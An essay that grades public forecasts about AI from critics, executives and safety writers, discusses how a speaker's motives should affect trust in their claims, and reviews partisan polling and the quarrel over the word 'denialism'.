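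Mathematics surprised people most. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand published AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would not solve a problem of the Millennium Prize class until about 2054. In November 2026, a month after Todd wrote, a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027, which scores 0.86.

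He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or fall back to the old pace, so he often predicted a pace in between, but the faster pace continued. He also hadn't appreciated that on a steady exponential trend, a benchmark score takes as long to go from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%.

Todd found that superforecasters and the public were the most pessimistic, experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. He writes that if the leaders said something would happen in six months, you would have done well to expect it in six to eighteen. But a company that plans its staffing around a date six months away is in trouble if the real date is eighteen months away.

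### Benchmarks against the economy

Many people have concluded that forecasters underestimated AI's test scores and overestimated its economic benefits. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's version of this, that models become more impressive as fast as optimists predict but more useful only as fast as pessimists predict.

The part about tests is largely right, though respondents to the AI Digest survey got most of their test predictions nearly right. Whether the part about the economy is right depends on what you measure and whom you ask. Every group that Todd and Epoch looked at underestimated revenue. Most of Todd's fellow panellists also expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now. In September 2026 Marcus was still citing Federal Reserve estimates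 of weak American productivity growth. There are narrower effects, though. A Stanford study found a 19% fall in entry-level employment in fields exposed to AI, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

The people who overestimated the economic effects were mostly executives. In *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), AI Forecast Ledger logs what it considers the loudest public predictions. Of the five it had settled by September, four had failed, including Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 and Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by then. The only correct one was the prediction of an olympiad medal.

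Revenue is also a poor measure of how useful AI is, because some managers buy software to look modern. A critic who accepts all these numbers can no longer say that nobody is buying AI, but can still think that the buyers are wasting their money.

### Two critics: Zitron and Marcus

Ed Zitron runs a public relations firm and writes a newsletter with more than 80,000 subscribers, in which he argues that the AI industry is a bubble and its products are barely useful. In September 2026 the programmer Dan Luu reviewed Zitron's predictions in a very long, very irritated post, *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*. Luu had seen a Reddit post mocking the predictions, suspected that its author had picked the worst ones, and asked ChatGPT for an unbiased list. He then read the original articles and removed predictions that ChatGPT had misread or that nobody could check.

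Luu found that Zitron was wrong about roughly everything that had come due. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", but its revenue rose 22% in 2025. He called Google's forecast of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot "so unrealistic that someone at Google should have been fired", but Gemini reached 750 million. He argued in 2024 that hallucinations were about as rare as they would get, which is roughly the opposite of Suleyman's mistake. *Ed Zitron’s AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026) quotes two more predictions from Luu's list. Zitron thought the coding company Cursor could not plausibly sell for even $10 billion, but it sold for $60 billion. He also expected the bubble to burst no later than the second quarter of 2026.

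Zitron doesn't give probabilities, so Luu infers them from his tone and rates some of his claims at 99.9999% or higher. At that confidence, a wrong claim scores almost 1, the worst possible score. If Zitron meant 90%, a wrong claim would still score 0.81. Luu says the review almost certainly contains errors and has already corrected one, about which OpenAI model Zitron meant. Zitron's mistakes about Cursor and Gemini don't depend on Luu's judgement.

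In November 2026, Zitron (2026) complained in *Premium* that people who call a bubble early are told that being early is the same as being wrong. This is a fair complaint about bubbles in general, since nobody can time them and a crash in 2028 would hurt as much as one in 2026. But he named a quarter, and that forecast has failed whatever happens later. Since then, according to Luu, most of his predictions have either lacked a date or not come due.

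Zitron was wrong about Cursor, but he may still be right about the bubble. A commenter whom Tsai quotes thinks he is right that AI companies' revenue may never cover what they have promised to spend, partly because customers will move to cheaper open models. The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* says that Zitron could argue either that today's customers cannot pay for the building boom or that today's use is a fad, but that he seldom does. Anyone worried about the bubble would do better to read people who make those arguments. Nick Heer urges broadcasters to turn to such people too, in *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?* on his blog, Pixel Envy.

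Gary Marcus has a much better record, though a mixed one. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet him a million dollars that it wouldn't be, and Marcus would have won. He has also said for years that language models make things up and that this would not go away soon, which is more accurate than what Suleyman said.

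Marcus was wrong about mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, forecast roughly the progress that followed, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", as Todd reports. Marcus's best-known essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", which came out in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, is harder to score. He can say that he only ever doubted whether making models bigger would be enough, and that today's systems also rely on tools and on training methods that hardly existed then. That is a fair reading of his argument, but the title includes no date or specific event, and most people who remember it took it to mean that progress was about to stop.

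At the end of 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, agreed on ten things that AI might or might not be able to do by the end of 2027. In September 2026, Marcus put the number achieved at "approximately zero". He is one of the two parties, so someone else should check his count. One of the ten is to learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours, and on the day Marcus published, ARC Prize listed a near-perfect score on its unfamiliar puzzle games. Those games are far simpler than most video games, so he may still be right, but his count now seems a little ungenerous.

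### Advocates and people who warn of catastrophe

On 31 August 2026, Musk forecast that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus points out that Musk had pushed his earlier date back by two years. The predicted date was about twenty months away in April 2024 and sixteen months away in August 2026. Marcus again offered him a million-dollar bet and got no answer.

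Geoffrey Hinton's remark about radiologists is probably the most quoted failed forecast in the field. At a 2016 conference in Toronto, he said that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, or possibly ten. AI Forecast Ledger files this under "Radiologists obsolete", marks it as a miss, and links to an August 2026 article which found that AI has changed radiologists' work a good deal without replacing them.

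Hinton correctly predicted that programs would get better at reading scans, though how often they beat a good radiologist depends on the scan. But he treated reading scans as a radiologist's whole job, and the rest of the job turned out to matter. His worst mistake was telling people to stop training radiologists. They take many years to train, so a country that had followed his advice would now be short of them. Even his ten-year deadline ran out in autumn 2026.

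Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose book predicts extinction if anyone builds superintelligence, has been forecasting since the 1990s. In 2022 the researcher Ben Garfinkel collected his early predictions in an essay arguing that people defer to him too much. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and, by default, to wipe out humanity. In 2001 he thought his own small team could build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. Later he argued that a small group might make the breakthrough without enormous computing power, but today's leading laboratories spend billions on it.

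Garfinkel chose examples that supported his case, and he acknowledged that Yudkowsky was about twenty when he made the nanotechnology forecast. One of Yudkowsky's later forecasts did better. Around the start of 2022, he and Paul Christiano, a researcher who expects AI to progress more smoothly, estimated the chance that an AI would win olympiad gold by 2025. Christiano said 8% and Yudkowsky said at least 16%. That gives Christiano a score of 0.85 and Yudkowsky a score of 0.71 or better, which also beats the superforecasters and experts in the tournament. One event is weak evidence, but somebody who cites the nanotechnology forecast and leaves this one out is not really scoring his record. His main prediction, about superintelligence, cannot be scored yet.

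Daniel Kokotajlo's reputation rests largely on "What 2026 Looks Like", a story he published in August 2021. More than a year before ChatGPT, he described chatbots that many people would talk to, training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars, a wave of hype, and the arrival of AI assistants in 2026. Hardly anyone else writing at the time came so close to what happened. He also wrongly expected the largest models to stop growing after 2023, and he thought AI would match experts at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, whereas Meta's program Cicero was beating most human players by 2022.

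Kokotajlo's story is hard to score because he attached no probabilities to its details, and readers who already know the outcome will notice the ones that came true. A story with ten independent details, each 80% likely, has about an 11% chance of getting them all right, so even a good forecaster could get several wrong. The fairest test would be to compare it with other stories from 2021, but there don't seem to be many.

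Overall, the world has moved somewhat more slowly than Kokotajlo's *AI 2027* scenario, but the scenario underestimated the leading company's revenue. Todd notes that this company was to have annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, whereas Anthropic had around $65 billion. Todd thinks the scenario is one of the most accurate forecasts anyone made, and adds that it used the dates its writers thought most likely, which were earlier than their median estimates. Kokotajlo has also changed his mind in public. In 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that he had cut his estimate of the METR time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, because agents had improved at coding faster than he expected.

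### How scorers cheat without meaning to

Someone who chooses which predictions to count can make almost anyone look like a fool or a prophet. AI Forecast Ledger picks loud predictions, which are mostly extreme, so a success rate of one in five is weak evidence about forecasters in general. The forum user simianwords posted a list of Zitron's predictions "so that you can see for yourself" whether he had a good record, and everything on the list counted against him. It would be fairer to score every prediction in one book, or all of a person's forecasts from one year, and to settle on the list before looking up what happened.

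The choice of which predictions to score can also make a record look better than it is. Zitron once predicted that within two years OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. The Reddit list counted this as a failure because OpenAI didn't collapse, but it did raise the money, so he was right. Luu left the prediction out because a company that loses money must do one or the other. Anyone could hide a terrible record behind forecasts that are almost certain to come true. Someone who makes ten bold forecasts at 99% and gets them all wrong has an average Brier score of 0.98. Adding 990 forecasts at 99.99%, all correct, lowers that average to below 0.01.

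Lenient grading is probably the most common fault in scoring predictions, and people are most lenient with themselves. Ray Kurzweil's admirers say that 86% of his predictions came true, but Luu graded the same predictions and got 7%. The State of AI Report, an annual review that publishes forecasts and then grades them, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses since 2018. That makes it right 48% of the time, or 57% if a partial hit earns half a point, and it rightly publishes both figures. Admirers can be lenient graders too. Zitron wrote in 2024 that AI video would not get "truly fixed" by waiting a year, and when the videos improved, a defender said that Zitron had meant "profitable" by "fixed".

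One remedy is to have someone with no stake grade the predictions. The writer Daniel Miessler instead had his own AI assistant grade nine years of his. *Everything Daniel Has Said About AI Since 2016, Graded by His AI* (Magnus, 2026), the resulting review, does at least disclose that Miessler built the grader. Another remedy is to look for your own failures on purpose. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor grades other people's forecasts and includes one of her own that she marks false, in which she doubted that models would manage a certain kind of word puzzle.

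Hindsight is harder to guard against because it feels like knowledge. Now that AI has kept to the faster pace, that outcome seems obvious, and a forecaster who hedged in early 2025 looks slow. To judge whether a forecast was reasonable, a scorer has to consider what people could have known when it was made, so it helps if forecasters write down their reasons. Hindsight also makes lucky forecasters look better. Someone who guessed 2026 for a Millennium problem without good reason would get the same Brier score as someone who reached the same forecast by working it out.

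Finally, scorers often count a prediction as a failure because it hasn't happened yet. Critics say that people who warn of extinction have been wrong for twenty years, and advocates say the same of people who warn of a bubble. A forecast with a deadline can't fail until that date. If it has no deadline, it should not be counted as a success or a failure, though it is fair to ask the forecaster for a date and to think less of one who refuses. Musk's latest forecast and Marcus's ten challenges both come due on 31 December 2027, so the two still have time to agree on who will judge the results.

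## Weighing motives and group loyalty

Musk and Marcus have public records that anyone can score. Most people who make claims about AI have no such record, so listeners often ask who gains if the claim spreads. That is a reasonable question about a chipmaker who says doom is impossible, or an illustrator who says image generators are useless. How much the answer should count depends mostly on whether others can check the claim.

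### A statement the speaker would make anyway

Suppose the head of an AI company, whose investors would welcome the news, announces that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is near. She would say this 90% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 1.125, so a listener who gave AGI a 20% chance of being near should now give it 22%. If a researcher with nothing to sell would say the same thing 60% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false, the ratio is 6, and the listener should go from 20% to 60%.

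If the executive instead says that AGI is *not* near, the listener should lower their estimate. By the same figures, she would say this 10% of the time if AGI were near and 20% if it weren't, so the listener's probability that AGI is near should fall from 20% to about 11%. A speaker's claim deserves more attention when it goes against her interest.

This calculation doesn't depend on whether she is lying. Someone who sincerely mistakes every new model for the breakthrough gives the same weak evidence as a fraud, since both would make the announcement whether or not there had been a breakthrough. The 80% is what matters, and a speaker's track record is the best guide to it. Early in 2026, just after his forecast for the end of 2025 had failed, Musk told an interviewer that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of 2026.

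Hearing from more executives doesn't help much. Ten independent statements, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.125, would raise the listener's probability from 20% to 45%. But heads of AI companies read each other's announcements and court the same investors, so their statements aren't independent and should raise it by less.

### What a motive cannot refute

The *genetic fallacy* is rejecting a claim because of where it came from. The name comes from a 1934 textbook by Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel. The chemist August Kekulé said the idea that benzene molecules are rings came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. A daydream is an unreliable source, but chemists could test the idea, and it was right.

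Anthropic has a very strong interest in people believing that Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. That would matter a great deal if the company had only announced the proof. But a computer checked every step, and independent verification followed within days, as Williams reports, so the company's interest now has no bearing on whether the theorem is true. When OpenAI blamed the test harness for GPT-5.6's poor score on ARC-AGI-3, its interest was a good reason to wait for an independent comparison. Once ARC Prize had found a similar gap, it made little sense to keep bringing up OpenAI's motive.

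Interests also affect which facts people mention, such as whether they quote the mean or the median water use of data centres. A listener who knows what the speaker wants knows what to look for, which is usually the figure the speaker left out.

In a 1941 essay, C. S. Lewis coined the word *Bulverism* for assuming, without checking, that someone is wrong and then explaining how they came to be so silly. He named it after an imaginary boy, Ezekiel Bulver, who hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother answer, "Oh, you say that because you are a man." A writer at The Deep Dish, who has come to think that fears of a machine apocalypse are mistaken, is embarrassed by how many fellow sceptics do this. Their favourite version is that technologists have reinvented religion. They may have, but that has no bearing on whether a superintelligent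 machine would be dangerous.

Guesses about motives also go wrong easily, because the guesser can seldom see the evidence. In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, deBoer argues that the hunger for deliverance through AI is emotional, and that it comes from dissatisfaction with modern life and the natural tendency to believe that one's own time is special. He then guesses that Mounk, who had criticised the "denialists", was angry because he now let language models do most of his writing. Mounk called this libellous, and deBoer added a note saying that he believed Mounk's denial but still thought the guess natural. deBoer makes a much better point about interests in the same essay when he says that the hosts of the podcast *Hard Fork* regularly interview people with money in AI. Listeners can check that against a list of guests, and it gives them a reason to look for other interviews.

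Some explanations of a speaker's motives fit anything the speaker does. When Amodei says that AI will cure most diseases, people say he is advertising, and when he says that it might escape human control, people say he is advertising its power. If he had said nothing, they could have accused him of hiding the danger to protect sales. Any of these accusations might be true, but someone who would have reached the same verdict in all three cases has learned nothing from what Amodei said.

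### A resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, publicly resigned, saying that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

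Coxon quit two months before his shares vested, which is strong evidence that he meant what he said. A week later the AI researcher Ben Goertzel offered a less flattering account. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) says he took the story more or less at face value until his son looked into it. According to Goertzel, Coxon had feared AI long before he joined either company and belonged to a network around effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose donors fund much of the research on AI safety. Goertzel says the network helped Coxon with timing and publicity, but grants that the fear "seems heartfelt".

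If Goertzel is right about Coxon's past, Coxon's resignation is weaker evidence than many people thought. Someone who already expected disaster might have quit whatever he saw inside, so we can learn little from his resignation about what the companies are doing. The fear could still be justified. This argument also doesn't apply to Hubinger, who kept his job and publicly admitted something few employers would want to hear. Goertzel has an interest too, since he has spent decades trying to build AGI and a slowdown might well stop him. That is a reason to check his account of Coxon's history, which other people can do.

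### Artists, academics and executives

In a 2026 essay, Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, professors and students connected with the Mind and Morality Lab at Boston University, argue that interests mislead both sides. They call the essay an adversarial collaboration, meaning joint work by people who disagree, and their views of AI range from cautious optimism to extreme worry. They think Musk, Altman and Amodei are probably not lying about how much AI will soon do, and have more likely "drunk their own Kool-Aid".

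The essay spends much longer on the critics. AI threatens the income of writers, illustrators, translators and musicians, and it makes daily work harder for teachers and editors. It also threatens their status, since knowledge that used to take years to acquire may become easy to get. Many of them already disliked the technology companies, and more did after several of the companies' leaders backed Trump. According to Kumar and colleagues, these people therefore have a strong need to condemn AI and will accept whatever argument is available. Newspapers and newsletters compete to supply such arguments, in what the essay, borrowing from Dan Williams, calls "a marketplace of rationalizations". Once a circle of friends agrees that AI is bad, saying so shows that you belong, and anyone who disagrees risks being attacked by the group.

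Kumar and colleagues try to avoid the genetic fallacy by answering three arguments directly. On the claim that language models are too unreliable for serious work, they reply that the models should be compared with whatever the user would otherwise rely on, and that many critics have only used models that are years out of date. On the claim that the models ruin the environment, they point out that a year of heavy chatbot use produces about 11 kilograms of carbon dioxide, compared with the average American's annual total of 14 tonnes. On the claim that companies built the models on theft, they argue that artists have always learned by imitation, and that creators may deserve licence fees but not a ban on training.

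Two other observations are meant to show critics' motives. Data centres had existed for decades, but environmental worry about them rose sharply only after people had other reasons to dislike AI. Academics and artists used to support Napster, remix culture and the pirate library Sci-Hub, but began defending copyright when the copying threatened them.

The second observation is stronger, although the people who once cheered for Napster may not be the ones now suing AI companies. An obvious alternative explanation for the first is that companies began building far more data centres at the same time. Residents of Cerrillos were also fighting Google's project before ChatGPT existed. According to the essay, all sides broadly agree on the environmental figures for a prompt, but estimates of its water use differ by more than ten times. The main conclusion about individual users still holds. Kumar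 and colleagues admit that they are less certain about theft, so at least one of the three arguments may not be weak.

The essay doesn't include any measurements of the critics. It identifies weak arguments and a group with a motive to like them, then infers that the motive explains why the group likes them. But people with no stake in a subject also repeat bad arguments about it, and they too will spread a false number from a respected newspaper. To test whether the motive makes a difference, researchers could give illustrators and, say, electricians the same flawed argument in two versions, one against AI and one against some other industry. If illustrators forgave the flaw more readily than electricians did, but only in the version about AI, that would be evidence of motivated reasoning.

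Critics can reply that the people AI affects know its harms best. Kumar and colleagues accept that intellectuals and artists are also experts on the institutions in question. They quote the psychologist Paul Bloom's remark that asking academics about ChatGPT is like asking taxi drivers about Uber, but the comparison supports the critics' reply as much as it undermines it. Taxi drivers were biased when they said Uber would ruin them, but they were right about their own trade. The price of a New York taxi medallion, the licence to operate a yellow cab, fell from over a million dollars in 2014 to a small fraction of that.

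People affected by AI know some parts of the subject much better than other parts. When the Society of Authors, a British trade union, surveyed its members in January 2024, 36% of the translators who answered and 26% of the illustrators said they had already lost work to generative AI. The survey probably attracted people with a grievance, so these percentages may be too high, but a translator who has lost a client knows about that loss firsthand. Her trade gives her no special knowledge of how much water a data centre uses or whether language models can reason.

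The same goes for executives, who have seen unreleased models and know what customers pay for. In both cases, the people with the most to gain or lose often know the most, so ignoring everyone with a stake in AI would mean listening mostly to people who know little about it. It makes more sense to believe each person roughly as far as their experience extends.

### Who amplified the attacks on safety advocates

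Coxon's post, which had 173 million views within weeks, set off an argument about money. Trump wrote that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX". Many Twitter accounts accused the people giving warnings of running a paid campaign, either for a left-wing agenda or to protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competition. Tyler Johnston investigated who was spreading this accusation, and his findings appeared in the newsletter Model Republic.

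In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts that pushed the accusation. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left" and criticising METR, and plotted how often each appeared per day. All nine had existed for a long time but rose sharply immediately after the resignation.

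A large part of the activity came from accounts tied to the AI industry, the White House or political operatives working for them. These included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, two industry-affiliated advocacy groups, Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, and the *All-In* podcast. But some of the heaviest posters had no known ties to the industry, and a few were on the left and dismissed the fears as hype. Johnston concedes that plenty of well-funded groups are also trying to warn people about AI's dangers, and says they deserve scepticism too. He concludes that the accusation applies equally to the accusers.

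That conclusion is fair but narrower than the question in his headline. Johnston searched for accounts that promoted a particular story, so he could not tell what share of Coxon's doubters had money at stake. The sudden jump is also weak evidence of coordination, because the news must have led Coxon's supporters to post far more that week too. Matching wording would be better evidence, and records of payment would settle the question. Eight months earlier, in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, Johnston (2026) had found that over a dozen conservative influencers posted suspiciously similar messages against a bill to keep advanced chips out of China.

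Johnston is not neutral. He founded the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns to hold AI companies to their promises, and OpenAI subpoenaed him in 2025. But the tweets are public, and anyone who distrusts him can collect them again.

The safety groups face much the same charge. The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) likens them to the "censorship industry" that it believes grew up around social media, in which supposedly neutral experts used fears about safety to gain power over companies. It calls METR Anthropic's favoured outside evaluator, and says that METR's head has argued for open borders and that METR works with the RAND Corporation, which gets more than half its money from the federal government.

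Some of this criticism deserves an answer. If a company can choose its own evaluator, people should ask whether a harsh evaluator would be invited back. But the opinions of METR's head about immigration have no bearing on how long a task an AI model can finish. And chains like the one from METR to RAND to the government would connect almost any research institute in Washington to almost anything. A better test for bias is whether a group ever publishes results that its supposed patrons would dislike. METR published the trial in which AI made programmers 19% slower, at a time when AI companies were selling coding tools.

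Companies make such accusations too. In October 2025, after OpenAI had subpoenaed several non-profit critics, one advocate said the company seemed convinced that its critics were part of a conspiracy led by Musk. The advocate denied this, pointing out that many people in AI safety are quite critical of Musk's own AI company, according to TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*. Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, said publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his whole career by saying so. His remark counts for more than the same words from a rival would, because he was criticizing his own employer.

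### Party, age and occupation

People also adopt opinions because their group holds them. AI is a useful case to watch because Americans formed groups around it only recently and are still moving between them.

Republicans used to worry about AI more than Democrats did. In 2021 and 2023 they were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By June 2025, Pew Research Center found the two parties level. In September 2026, two polls with different questions found Democrats much more worried than Republicans: YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) and an AP-NORC survey reported in Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026).

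| Poll | What people said | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | More concerned than excited | 51% | 50% |
| YouGov, September 2026 | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% |
| Labow, September 2026 | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% |

The questions differ, so the table can't show how far the gap has grown since 2025, but the gap has clearly changed direction, probably in part because of which party is in power. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, based on a February 2026 survey, describes a similar reversal over whether the government can regulate AI effectively. By then a Republican was president, and few of the people who changed their minds can have studied the regulators first.

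Even so, more than half of Republicans think AI is moving too fast. Similar shares of both parties told AP-NORC that the government should prioritize keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. The parties disagreed more about the environment and competition with other countries.

Neither party is clearly more trusted on AI yet. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a September New York Times/Siena poll in which voters trusted Republicans slightly more. Later that month, AP-NORC had Democrats ahead by two points, which is within the margin of error. In early October, Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) put Democrats nine points ahead, with 44% trusting neither party or unsure, compared with 20% on immigration. Navigator works with progressive groups, so the nine-point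 lead is worth checking against a second poll.

Navigator found that Republicans' net favourability towards AI rose from −1 point in September to +15 in October, which suggests their views were not hardening. The shift came soon after Trump held a summit with AI companies and told them to regulate themselves, so loyalty to him may explain some of it. But 59% of Americans had heard little or nothing about this, and Republicans had been just as favourable in December 2025. The September result may reflect a brief scare after the warnings from Coxon and Amodei. Republicans in a single poll are also a small sample, so some of the 16-point rise may be chance.

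Over the longer term, Americans seem to have become more negative about AI overall rather than more polarised. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* reports that the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026, while the share who were more excited fell from 18% to 9%. If the country were polarising, both shares should have grown as the middle shrank. Most of the rise in concern came by 2023, and since then the age groups have moved in different directions. Concern rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 but fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that Pew's latest survey, from October 2026, found more Americans worried about the speed of AI, and that young adults drove a rise in concern about its effects on education and the environment.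 These surveys question different people each time, so they can't show whether individuals with strong views have become harder to persuade.

Occupation seems to matter more than party. In Pew surveys published in April 2025, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, against 17% of the public. The experts know more about the technology, and many of them also earn their living from it. Either could explain their optimism, and the surveys cannot separate the two explanations, which is the same difficulty as with the illustrators.

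### Genetically modified food and nuclear power

Researchers have studied group loyalty and overconfidence for much longer in disputes over other technologies. In the best-known recent study, from 2019, Philip Fernbach and colleagues asked a representative sample of American adults how strongly they opposed genetically modified food and how well they thought they understood it, then tested them with true-or-false questions about science and genetics. The more strongly people opposed the food, the lower they scored and the better they thought they understood it. The paper's title summarizes the finding that extreme opponents "know the least but think they know the most". Results were similar in France and Germany and in a study of gene therapy, but attitudes to climate change did not show the pattern.

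This finding is hard to apply to AI's critics. Fernbach's team could treat strong opposition as a likely mistake because scientists largely agree that genetically modified food is safe to eat, but experts have no comparable agreement about AI's future. The study also quizzed people on science in general but asked how well they understood modified food in particular. Someone who opposes such food because a few companies own the seeds may know a lot about patents and nothing about chromosomes.

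Later work complicated the finding. In 2022 Nicholas Light, Fernbach and colleagues found the same pattern across seven subjects, including vaccines and nuclear power, though it was weaker where opinion followed political lines. A year later, Simone Lackner and colleagues reanalysed four large surveys covering thirty years in Europe and the United States. They measured overconfidence by how often people gave a wrong answer when they could have said "don't know". It peaked among people with a middling knowledge of science, who also had the least positive attitudes towards science. So the people most sure of themselves may be those who know a little rather than those who know least. Enthusiasts may be overconfident too, so a similar study of AI would have to include the most extreme of them.

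Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, argued that people fit their beliefs about risk to the values of their group, a theory known as *cultural cognition*. He thought this explained disagreements about risk better than ignorance did. In an experiment published in 2011, he and his colleagues showed Americans a fictional scientist with excellent qualifications, varied the scientist's opinion, and asked whether he was a trustworthy expert. On the burial of nuclear waste, people who distrust business and favour equality were more likely to call him an expert if he said it was dangerous, while people who favour free markets and respect authority were more likely to do so if he said it was safe. A 2012 study found that the two groups disagreed most about climate change among the people who knew the most science, with a similar pattern for nuclear power. In Kahan's view, clever people are better at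 defending what their group believes.

Critics have challenged both parts. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argued in 2020 that experiments like the one with the fictional scientist cannot separate loyalty from honest prior belief. Even an unbiased person who is already 95% sure that buried waste will leak would think that a stranger who says it won't is probably less reliable than he looks. The evidence that skill makes people more partisan is also disputed. Kahan had reported that Americans who were good with numbers were the most biased when they interpreted figures about gun control, but in 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand found no such link in a large random sample.

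A group's opinion of a technology can also change. According to Pew, the share of Americans who want more nuclear power plants rose from 43% in 2020 to 56% in 2024, with gains in both parties.

Two people who start with different priors will judge the same AI researcher differently even if neither cares what their friends think. So a disagreement that follows party lines is not enough to show that an opponent is motivated by group loyalty. Better evidence would be a person who changes position when their party does, without having learned anything new.

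### The symmetry test

You can quickly check whether you are weighing someone's financial interest or using it as an excuse by asking whether you would still bring it up if the same person, with the same money at stake, had said something you like.

Somebody who dismisses Huang's "0%" because Nvidia sells the chips should also consider that Bender and Hanna sell a book that calls AI a con. Huang's interest is larger by billions of dollars, so a reader can reasonably discount his unsupported word more heavily, but should still consider both interests and then read the arguments. People who believe Amodei when he warns about AI but not when he promises cures need a reason other than his job, because he had the same job both times.

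The test is easiest to fail with a source whose findings have pleased both sides. Critics quote METR's finding that AI slowed experienced programmers down, and advocates quote its finding that the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling. The same organisation, with the same head and the same connections at RAND, produced both. People fail the test if they trust the finding that suits them and blame the other on METR's motives, whether they are critics who accuse it of serving Anthropic or advocates who accuse it of trying to embarrass the industry.

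## Telling criticism from dogmatic rejection

People who suspect an opponent of group loyalty sometimes go further and accuse them of *denialism*, the systematic rejection of well-established facts, whatever the evidence. The word comes from disputes over HIV, smoking and climate change, and calling someone a denialist implies that their arguments need no answer. Advocates of AI have used the word against critics since 2025, and in September 2026 a writer for The Nation used it against people who dismiss AI's dangers.

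### The quarrel over the word

Louis Rosenberg has worked with neural networks since 1989 and runs Unanimous AI. Late in 2025 he published versions of an essay in Big Think and VentureBeat arguing that the public had fallen into "a collective state of AI denial". OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed many users that summer, and pundits were saying that progress had hit a wall. Rosenberg took the denial to be the first stage of grief at the prospect of machines that outthink people. He countered talk of a bubble with a survey in which 85% of organisations had increased their spending on AI in 2025 and 91% planned to increase it again.

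Rosenberg was right that progress had not stopped. But his spending figures are poor evidence against a bubble, because company spending also rises during a bubble. He added that 20% of organisations already got tangible value from generative AI, but that means 80% either didn't or couldn't tell. He also attributed his opponents' views to grief before he had shown that those views were wrong, a fallacy C. S. Lewis called Bulverism.

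But he has warned about superintelligence for more than a decade. According to Voices of VR (2026), a podcast whose host was on his team, he also argued the side against AI in a debate at a 2026 trade show. He wants people to admit that the technology is powerful because he is afraid of what it will do.

Of the three kinds of press coverage that Yascha Mounk calls denial, only the articles that call AI incompetent come close to rejecting settled facts. Whether a model is a parrot depends partly on what "parrot" means, and the claim about AI's effect on the economy is a forecast. Mounk himself gives a good reason why that forecast might hold for some time. In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists* he says that AI now matches the best doctors at many tasks, yet medicine has hardly changed, because regulation is strict and doctors want to keep their jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect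 slow effects for much the same reason. Mounk thinks it would be foolish to expect these barriers to last forever, but he doesn't say when they will fall.

In Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?*, the lawyer Richard Stevens makes the basic objection that Rosenberg slid from denialism, the rejection of established facts, to denial, an ordinary human reaction to bad news. Someone who said that language models are fake and nobody uses them would be a denialist, but someone who says the boom is a bubble might just be wrong. Stevens calls the label "poisoning the well", which means discrediting people in advance so that nobody weighs what they say. His distinction is correct, although Mind Matters belongs to the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design against the consensus of biologists and so has its own reasons to dislike the word "denialist".

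In January 2026 Bender gave a different answer in *Resistance Isn't Denialism*. She said that critics like her are neither afraid nor badly informed, but reject the premises of the discussion, such as that "AI" is a single thing and that it is inevitable. Ethan Mollick had complained on a podcast about critics who say that AI is a scam and will go away, and so take no part in working out how to limit its harms. Bender objected that she and Hanna had written a whole book about the harms.

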